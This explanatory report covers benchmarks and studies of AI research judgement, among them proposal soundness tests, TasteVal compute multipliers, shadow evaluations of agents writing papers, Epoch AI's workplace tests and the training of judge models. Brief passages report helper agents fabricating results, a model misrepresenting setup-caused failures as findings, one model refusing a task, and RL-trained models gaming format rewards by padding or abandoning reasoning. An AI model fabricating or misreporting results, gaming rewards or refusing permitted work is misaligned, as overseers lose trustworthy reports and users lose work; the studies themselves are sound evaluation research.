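Whether a proposal's experiments could test its hypothesis at all is a narrower question that leaves less room for differences in taste. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and removed the results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound based on the ICLR reviewers' soundness scores, leaving out papers with middling scores or much disagreement among reviewers.

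In tests by Ho and colleagues, twelve models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to reject anything that was not clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the best model under the ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones.

| Instructions | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals accepted | Average of the two |
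|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 91.8% | 58.9% |
| Strict | 80.1% | 36.2% | 58.2% |

A model that guessed would average 50%, regardless of which answer it favored. Stricter instructions made the models judge proposals more harshly but did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

The labels are imperfect because the conference's reviewers had seen the results, and a disappointing result can make a design look worse. To check this, twelve machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. SoundnessBench comes closer than TASTE to measuring a property of the proposal itself, but it doesn't measure whether a sound experiment is worth the money.

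### Predicting citations

*TastyBench* avoids expert opinions by using citations. Its creators counted each paper's citations over the first 15 months after publication and fitted a straight line:

$$\text{citations}(t)=a+bt$$

The slope *b* is a paper's citation velocity. The researchers reasoned that a paper that quickly gathers citations has probably helped other researchers make progress. Models compared short descriptions of 38 reinforcement learning papers, and the test measured how closely the resulting ranking matched the ranking by citation velocity.

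Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, the leading models of late 2025, all did badly. They did no better when explicitly told to predict citations. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro read the papers' introductions and methods sections, which often revealed results, its ranking correlated with the actual ranking at only 0.525.

These failures are weak evidence about taste, because citations also reflect fame and computing budgets, and the sample included no unsuccessful papers, since all 38 already had at least 20 citations. Nobody measured how well people do on the task, so it may be impossible to predict the slopes from a paragraph about the method.

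### Matching what researchers did next

Another test is whether models choose the next step that a project's own authors recommended. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) described a project's results and offered two next steps, the project authors' choice and one borrowed from a similar paper. They showed each of 80 pairs in both orders and counted a success only if the model chose the project authors' direction both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Eight models scored between 45.0% and 67.5%. Ten people who saw each pair in only one order, where guessing would succeed half the time, chose the project authors' direction in 61.1% of their answers.

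In 80% of the pairs, the authors' direction was the one worded more like the project description, so a crude rule that always picked the closer wording would have matched the authors' choices more often than any model did. Trehan and Chopra don't treat those choices as correct, and they describe their results as a profile of model preferences.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' proposals with the later work of whole research communities. Six models read literature published up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The team then checked the proposals against 11,566 papers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

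The comparison has two parts. For citations, the team measured how much the reference lists of a human paper *h* and an AI proposal *a* overlapped:

$$J(h,a)=\frac{|C_h\cap C_a|}{|C_h\cup C_a|}$$

Here *C* is the set of papers each document cites. If two documents cite 20 papers each and have five in common, they share 5 of 35 distinct papers, for a score of 0.14. The team compared each document with its closest counterpart on the other side, averaged the scores in each direction, and combined the two averages. To compare ideas, the team used a judge model to match summaries of the problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Rarer types of match counted for more. In machine learning systems, for example, 28% of human papers shared a problem with another human paper but only 4% shared an approach, so a match on approach counted about two and a half times as much.

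Human papers did not often match one another either, and the team used their score against one another as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. Human papers scored only 10.5–13.9% on ideas, so the AI proposals matched around 2% of the weighted content of human papers.

The basic comparison favoured people because it set 300 AI proposals against thousands of papers, and a larger collection offers more chances of a match. When the team had two models write as many proposals as there were papers, the scores rose only gradually and levelled off far below the human level. People still had an advantage because authors in 2026 could read each other's new work, while the models' literature stopped in 2025. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

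AI proposals matched human papers more often on the problem than on the approach. In one example, a human paper and an AI proposal both aimed to reduce the time a language model wastes loading parts of itself from slower memory. The human authors trained the model to reuse parts it had recently loaded. The AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it would need next. This counts as a miss on approach, although the comparison doesn't show that the AI's approach would work less well.

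### What blinded experts thought

Zhong and colleagues checked whether unmatched proposals were bad or merely different. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told which was which.

| Average score out of 100 | Human papers | AI proposals | AI proposals with a human match | AI proposals without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
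| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 38.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The reviewers preferred the human papers, especially on expected success. But they identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so prejudice against AI could explain some of the difference. They also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. The reviewers expected these proposals to succeed less often, but rated them only 1.3 points lower overall than the matched ones. Those expectations are predictions, and specialists have done poorly at predicting results. The evidence supports a modest link between whether a proposal matches human work and how likely reviewers think it is to succeed.

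Across the six models, those that matched more human ideas tended to receive lower quality ratings. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5, so a company that chose a model by its matching score would have picked the one with the lowest-rated proposals. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

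Vague proposals might explain part of this, because a broad idea is easier to match. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5 models beat GPT-4.1 at forecasting later papers and also made broader forecasts, though the team could not tell how much the breadth had helped. On the 500 more specific tasks in *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents made another kind of error, sometimes citing relevant evidence but still forecasting the wrong thing.

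Matching also penalizes originality, because a proposal that nobody else thought of scores nothing in the year it appears, whether it is good or bad. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such scoring rewards rediscovering the one path a field happened to take, and that judges who compare proposals freely are swayed by writing style and the order in which proposals are presented. The paper's alternative is to require every proposal to specify the observation that would prove it wrong. This makes the proposed tests easier to compare, but a trivial hypothesis can meet the requirement as easily as an important one.

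### Ranking their own experiments

In rTaste, Kanke tested proposals by running them rather than relying only on opinions. Each agent read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments, ranked them, and forecast their results. Kanke then ran all five, and three AI auditors later judged whether each experiment was valid and how valuable it was. rTaste also used stronger models than IdeaTaste, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

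The agents proposed many reasonable experiments. The evaluators judged 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents were less good at choosing among their ideas. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. The agent's first choice matched the auditors' favourite 3 percentage points more often than that experiment did (95% confidence interval −8 to 15), and the two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. First choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

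Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the result passed the threshold that the agent had set and 0 if it did not:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who used only the success rate on the other papers, so they could predict results to some extent. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five short proposals, did about as well. The agents' extra reading and experiment design gave them no measurable advantage.

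The auditors' preferences limit what the rankings can show. Two of the three auditors were also among the six models tested, and all three tended to rank obvious follow-ups higher. An agent that favored unusual experiments might therefore have scored badly even if its choices were good. No people took the test, and the agents knew that every experiment would run, so their rankings had no consequences. rTaste measures soundness fairly directly, but it again measures value by agreement with a group, this time of AI models.

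### Do the results agree?

| Study | What counted as right | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | A confident researcher's preference | Up to 60% | 77% |
| Ho and colleagues | Reviewers' scores for soundness | 58.9% on average | Not tested |
| *TastyBench* | Citation velocity | Correlation of 0.525 with generous hints | Not tested |
| Trehan and Chopra | The authors' next step | 45.0–67.5% (chance: 25%) | 61.1% (chance: 50%) |
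| Zhong and colleagues | Papers published the following year | 18% of the human level on ideas | 100% by definition |
| Kanke | AI auditors' favourite experiment | 38% (chance: 20%) | Not tested |

General-purpose models were unreliable judges of proposals across the studies, but the studies do not consistently show that people were much better. Only TASTE compares models and people on the same choices, and the advantage it found for people shrinks when a few frequently occurring proposals are removed. IdeaTaste shows that AI proposals differ from human research, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that AI ideas cluster around a narrower set of patterns than human ideas, but neither finding establishes that the human choices were better.

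The models' most consistent weakness is in whether an idea will work. Models judged feasibility poorly in Ideation Arena, reviewers doubted that the AI proposals in IdeaTaste would succeed, and effectiveness scores fell much further for AI ideas than for human ones after researchers carried them out. TASTE is a partial exception, because models weighted tractability about as heavily as the researchers did. The human specialists who predicted results no better than chance had the same weakness, so it may come partly from judging ideas on paper.

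Models do better when the goal is fixed and they can run pilot experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used language models without special training to choose which of an agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run pilot experiments first.

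## How well do AI agents choose and run experiments?

Besides judging proposals, researchers run experiments and usually use each result to decide what to run next, so a later choice can make up for a poor first one. In 2026 tests of this cycle, the best AI model needed less experimental compute than human experts when given a fixed problem and a score to improve, but agents given only a research question wrote papers that experts firmly rejected.

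### TasteVal's tasks and rules

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal from eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data, pretraining language models and making models resist malicious prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that models cannot train on them, but they published the instructions for one task they left out of the test. In that task, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts unseen text, averaged over the nine languages. The languages count equally, although the web text includes about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher therefore has to find out how many times the model can usefully train on the same Zulu pages,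 and how much spam and boilerplate to remove.

The same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiments that every Researcher designs. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia processor widely used for AI, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Only one experiment can run at a time. Thinking does not count toward the 40 hours, so Researchers can think for as long as they like within the 120.

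Jaffe and Sherburn took several steps to keep the Coder's judgement out of the results. The Coder isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. One AI monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and another rejects reports in which the Coder suggests what to try next. The Researcher can see how each submission scores on the validation set, but the final result comes from a separate test set whose scores stay hidden.

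For comparison, 24 human experts took the Researcher's role. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4–16 hours reading about the relevant field first. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. Each model made six attempts per task, and its average across all six was compared with that baseline.

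### From two score curves to one number

Calculating a compute multiplier requires a score that both the expert and the model reached, but their final scores rarely match. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's full 40 hours, but only the hours the stronger run took to first reach that score. If a model took 20 hours to reach the expert's final score, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2, however much it improved afterwards. If the model finished with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean over attempts and then tasks, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1.

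This comparison stops working when the two runs are far apart. A model that finishes below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier whether it is slightly or hopelessly worse. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore added GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 as further reference points. They compared each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as contemporaries of Opus 4.8, and then converted the result:

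$$M_{\text{model vs experts}}=M_{\text{model vs reference}}\times M_{\text{reference vs experts}}$$

If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.3 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 2.6. The figures for the newest models therefore rely partly on an indirect comparison with the experts, through Opus 5.0. Comparing every model directly with the experts hardly changed the estimated rate of progress.

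### Much faster, slightly better

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table shows some of their results. In the last column, a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
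| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its multiplier was nearly the same (2.25) when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the other seven. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including processor time, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

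Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's result. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. This acceleration appeared in at least 91% of their statistical resamples under almost every variation of the method, though excluding the two newest models lowered the share to 82%. Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8) and did not clearly accelerate.

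The two measures can grow at different rates because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of experimental compute adds a fixed amount *b* to the final score. A model with a multiplier of *M* gets as much out of 40 hours as the expert would get out of 40 × *M* hours, so its final score is

$$s=1+b\log_2 M$$

Doubling the multiplier therefore adds only *b* to the score. If *b* is 0.12, Opus 5.5's final score of 1.14 corresponds to a multiplier of 2.3.

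The gap between the measures is larger where the expert's progress has nearly stopped. If an expert spends the last 20 hours improving from 0.95 to 1.00, a model that finishes at 1.00 instead of 0.95 has a 5% better result but twice the multiplier, 1 instead of 0.5. Part of the acceleration since December 2025 may have come from models reaching the flat end of the experts' progress curves.

A company short of processors would gain a lot from reaching the same result in less than half the time. But the final scores are better evidence of whether AI can find results that people would miss, and on those the best model was only modestly ahead of the best expert.

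### How the models used their 40 hours

Experts proposed about 49 experiments per run, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each proposed about 24. Fable 5.1 often combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts also cancelled about five experiments per run. Fable 5.1 cancelled fewer than one, mostly because of bugs, and seldom dropped an idea partway through.

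Newer models are better at making progress throughout a run. After the first 30 hours, Fable 5.1 still found a better submission in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often improved little on their first working solution and spent the remaining time adjusting its hyperparameters.

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers. If a researcher tries ten training changes that have no effect, and the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the ten will still look about 1.5 points better than the average. A researcher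 who hasn't measured the noise may build on that change. This mistake does little harm in TasteVal, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with low-noise scores, but it could lead a company to waste a large training run.

More thinking between experiments probably helps. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning effort and 1.29 at the highest. When Jaffe and Sherburn then required it to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, its multiplier rose by a further 38%, although the data are also compatible with no improvement. With the extra thinking, Opus 5.0 often predicted an experiment's result and listed conditions for stopping it early.

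Models are also getting better at predicting results, but slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of always repeating the previous score and the limit set by random noise. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The compute multiplier has risen much faster, so better prediction probably explains only part of its rise.

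To find out whether the models' submissions contained new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and put 540 of them into four classes:

- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of known components.
- **Modified:** a combination in which at least one known component has a changed structure.
- **Invented:** a submission with at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

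None of the 540 counted as Invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs. Successful runs mostly combined known components in new ways. The experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. The absence of inventions therefore doesn't distinguish models from people, and it may only mean that known methods are the best use of 40 hours on one processor.

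### Is it taste or metric optimization?

A high score on TasteVal might show skill at raising a number rather than judgement about research. Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, made this objection to earlier tests of AI research. They argue that researchers often cannot tell immediately whether they have succeeded, and may have to backtrack or try an unconventional approach. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up progress on narrow goals with clear scores, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubt this will lead to explosive progress in general.

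To test how much their results depended on a clear score, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule and the validation data on four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts who set the baseline had known the scoring rule.

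Both models responded by making their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often chose public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 usually held out some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted the real scores poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of experimental taste, and the newer model seems to have been better at it. But this version of the test still had a fixed score, and the models knew roughly what they were supposed to achieve.

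Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of the objection, acknowledging that the strongest submissions came from "shallow and moderate optimization", that scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and that TasteVal does not measure how well agents choose problems. Researchers at AI companies also use far more than one processor, run experiments in parallel and coordinate with colleagues. If agents are improving more slowly at these other parts of research, forecasts based on the three-month doubling time will be too fast.

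They also say the multipliers might be too low, because they made little effort to find the best setup for each model, and a model that could spend as much money as an expert might do much better. They found no sign that separating the Researcher from the Coder made the models look less capable. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the split and 0.80 when it wrote and ran all the code itself, although the uncertainty was large.

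TasteVal resembles some commercially valuable research. Its results are good evidence that AI can help a team choose its next experiment when the team has a clear goal, such as cheaper training, but much weaker evidence about research in which the team must first work out what to measure.

### Two research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two AI papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. The team, from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, calls the method a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their paper, and the original researchers then review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

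The first question was whether one can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The second was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The alarm should go off when a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change harmlessly. The original authors wrote both questions without hinting at promising approaches.

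Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and used OpenClaw as its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, a separate budget for processors, and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews from several AI tools.

Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the paper on personality traits a 2 and the paper on the alarm a 1. They criticized the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing. But they were impressed by the literature reviews, thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and found a few minor results interesting.

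Engineering did not limit the agents, who fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only three times, to repair a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

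### What went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to learn why the papers were poor, and found that the agents had settled on a direction too early. The agent working on personality traits planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. When the first method gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based mostly on small experiments with artificial changes to the data.

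That second agent then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had looked for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, the lead author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because the failure of a few attempts does not show that all others would fail. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report a lack of progress, which may have encouraged this conclusion. Still, more than 100 hours remained before the original deadline, enough time to start again.

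The agents also made poor use of criticism. They revised their papers about fifteen times, and their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews mentioned many of the faults the human experts later considered most serious, such as hand-picked examples. But the reviews listed those faults among many small ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the human reviewers, said that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

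Kirgis and colleagues consider it possible that models can recognize bad research before they can produce good research. These AI reviews don't establish that, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. GPT-5.4 did reject everything in SoundnessBench when given strict instructions.

Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though they had instructions to use it and could check the balance at any time. They also lost track of other instructions as the days went by. Both papers went over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

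Kirgis and colleagues found no faked or hidden results in the final papers. Five times, helper agents made up or misrepresented results, but the agent in charge, which had instructions to check their work, caught the error each time. The agents in charge also dropped attractive claims when further tests failed. In the study of personality traits, the agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and honestly reported that the result overturned the paper's main claim. Honesty about negative results is a valuable part of experimental taste, but it did not help the agents find a better idea.

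### How far can two papers go?

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written both, and they had spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the test. To reduce this risk, they included collaborators with other views and released the reviews and many of the logs. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became locked into their early conclusions.

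A poor scaffold could also explain some failures. The bug in OpenClaw forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased part of the agent's working memory. To test this explanation, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days and leaving too little for larger experiments and writing. It improved on the earlier attempt by finding a dataset with real rather than artificial changes, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. The failures therefore don't seem specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, though this check covered only one question.

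The study also lacks a comparison with outside experts working under the same conditions. Given six days to answer either question, many would probably have failed to write an acceptable NeurIPS paper. In the conference's 2021 experiment, each committee accepted fewer than a quarter of the submissions, most of which had presumably taken much longer to write. The rejections alone are therefore weak evidence of how agents compare with people. The logs are more informative because they record agents abandoning good ideas after tiny experiments and leaving most of the budget unspent, which would be mistakes for any researcher.

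### The same model in both tests

Both tests evaluated Opus 4.8, so the difference between their results cannot be due to one using a weaker model. In TasteVal, its final scores were about as good as the best experts' and its compute multiplier was 0.84. In the shadow evaluations, its papers received the two lowest possible ratings.

One plausible explanation is that agents can recover from bad judgement when they get a clear score. Fable 5.1 in TasteVal and Opus 4.8 in the shadow evaluations both read too much into single results. In TasteVal, a Researcher who makes this mistake soon gets another score and can change course. An agent in the shadow evaluations that drops a promising hypothesis after a small, badly designed experiment gets no such correction. The AI reviewers could tell the agents that their papers were weak, but not which abandoned ideas deserved a second look.

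But the tests differ in other ways too. Unlike TasteVal, the shadow evaluations required a new contribution to science and a long, readable paper. TasteVal's experts also succeeded without inventing anything. Both tests required careful use of a limited budget, but only the shadow evaluations let agents stop before it ran out. Withholding the scoring rule in TasteVal left all these differences in place, and it seemed to halve the multiplier rather than reduce it to almost nothing. The lack of a clear score may therefore be only part of why the agents' papers failed.

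The contrast also does not show how much open-ended research AI companies need. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the progress in leading models depends on such research and how much comes from improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they still could not write a good paper on their own.

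### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI has tested newer models on tasks that its employees regularly complete, a more realistic standard than writing a conference paper in six days. In the first round, in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the results with the criteria it applies to its own staff, and a score of 100% meant that it could hand the task over to AI.

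Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier criteria first. For example, they found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. If an employee had submitted any of the results, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

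In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked and the numbers were real, but the conclusion was wrong because GPT-6 Astra had not checked whether its own setup could have caused the failures.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the two that led its capability index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects from a contractor. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the index, so this general measure of capability did not predict which model would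 do the work better.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Relying on first attempts resembles the early commitment that Kirgis and colleagues saw in older models, so the problem has not disappeared in newer ones. These results come from one organization with its own preferences, and some of its tasks, such as graphic design, have little to do with research taste. But the results show the same weaknesses in work that people at Epoch AI complete successfully.

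The gap may still be closing quickly. The best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Epoch AI dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Models are less reliable at recognizing when a result still needs improvement. Hong found that they preferred their own output even when a person had produced something better.

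## How could research judgement be trained into a model?

A company can wait for its models' judgement to improve along with their other abilities, or train judgement directly. Direct training needs either examples of good and bad research choices or a score for each choice the model makes. Researchers have considered five sources of these examples or scores, from the citation record, which costs almost nothing, to real experiments, which can cost hundreds of dollars per score.

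### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations than the other. They used reinforcement learning to train a model called Scientific Judge, which reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one paper. The model gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 for picking the other.

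The best version, with 30 billion parameters, was correct on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was swapped, so guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy was just as high on papers from 2025, which were newer than the training data. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when both papers came from the same academic's circle or covered similar topics, so the model had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

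Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads a paper and writes *G* follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. The reward for idea *i* is the share of these comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(o_i,o_j)$$

Here *s* is 1 if the judge prefers idea *o<sub>i</sub>* to idea *o<sub>j</sub>*, and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an idea that beats six of the other seven earns 0.86, even if all eight are bad, because the reward only ranks ideas within the group.

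Three other language models compared the generator's ideas from before and after training. A majority chose the later ideas 81.5% of the time for a 30-billion-parameter generator and 76.5% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter one. Nobody tested the ideas in experiments, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

Much of the improvement may also have had little to do with citations. The larger generator's ideas still won 73.0% of the time when the team trained it with a judge that had received no citation training. Training against almost any language model may teach a generator to write ideas that other language models rate highly. Training the judge on citations raised the win rate by another 8.5 points, and only experiments could show whether that gain reflects better research.

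### Journal decisions

Gong and colleagues trained models on the standing of the journal that published a paper. They reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without the methods, results or names. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on correct answers, to predict which of four tiers the journal belonged to. Training minimizes

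$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(\text{tier}\mid\text{pitch})$$

which is small when the model gives the correct tier a high probability.

The best model scored 59.2% on 120 pitches from management research, where guessing would score 25%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6%, and eleven general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. Across eight social sciences, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. The 24 main models together required about $80 in fees and 72 hours on a single processor.

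The comparison with editors gives the models an advantage, because they had seen 4,479 examples with answers, while each editor rated eight pitches without any such practice. A typical pitch also received only about three expert ratings, so the majority verdict reflected few opinions. Editors normally see methods and results too, and a model that predicts their decisions from the question alone may mostly have learned which questions prestigious journals like. An AI company could train a model on conference decisions in the same way, but the model would learn to predict what conferences accept rather than what improves the company's products.

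Reasoning helps models in mathematics, but in management, models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering did worse than models trained to answer immediately. This may be because editors' standards are hard to put into words. However, nobody can check the reasons for an immediate answer. The models were much more accurate when they were confident, so an organization could use the confident predictions and leave the other cases to people.

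### Known results

Benchmark results depend less on opinion. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* describes a dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards for language tasks. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to predict which idea in a pair had scored higher. Again counting only answers that stayed the same when the two ideas were swapped, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

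The model's advantage disappeared in other fields. On leaderboards for tasks such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both beat guessing, but the small model seems to have learned more about language-processing methods than about judging experiments in general. It did better on the pairs Wen and colleagues had collected from conference papers, where its best variant scored 67.5%. The team has not yet shown that such a model helps anyone choose better projects.

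The team also trained versions that explain their choices. During reinforcement learning, these versions earned 3 points for a correct answer, lost 3 for a wrong one, and earned up to 1 point for using the required format. One version stopped reasoning partway through training but still earned the format points. When the team penalized answers shorter than 600 characters, it repeated three or four sentences to reach that length. Another version gave superficial reasons, such as one idea being more recent, even when neither description mentioned a date.

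The version that had stopped reasoning was still right 72.7% of the time, so no one could have told from its accuracy alone that its explanations were worthless. The team got coherent explanations, at 71.4% accuracy, by first training the model on a small set of explanations from real papers, though this did not work with every training method.

### Researchers' own choices

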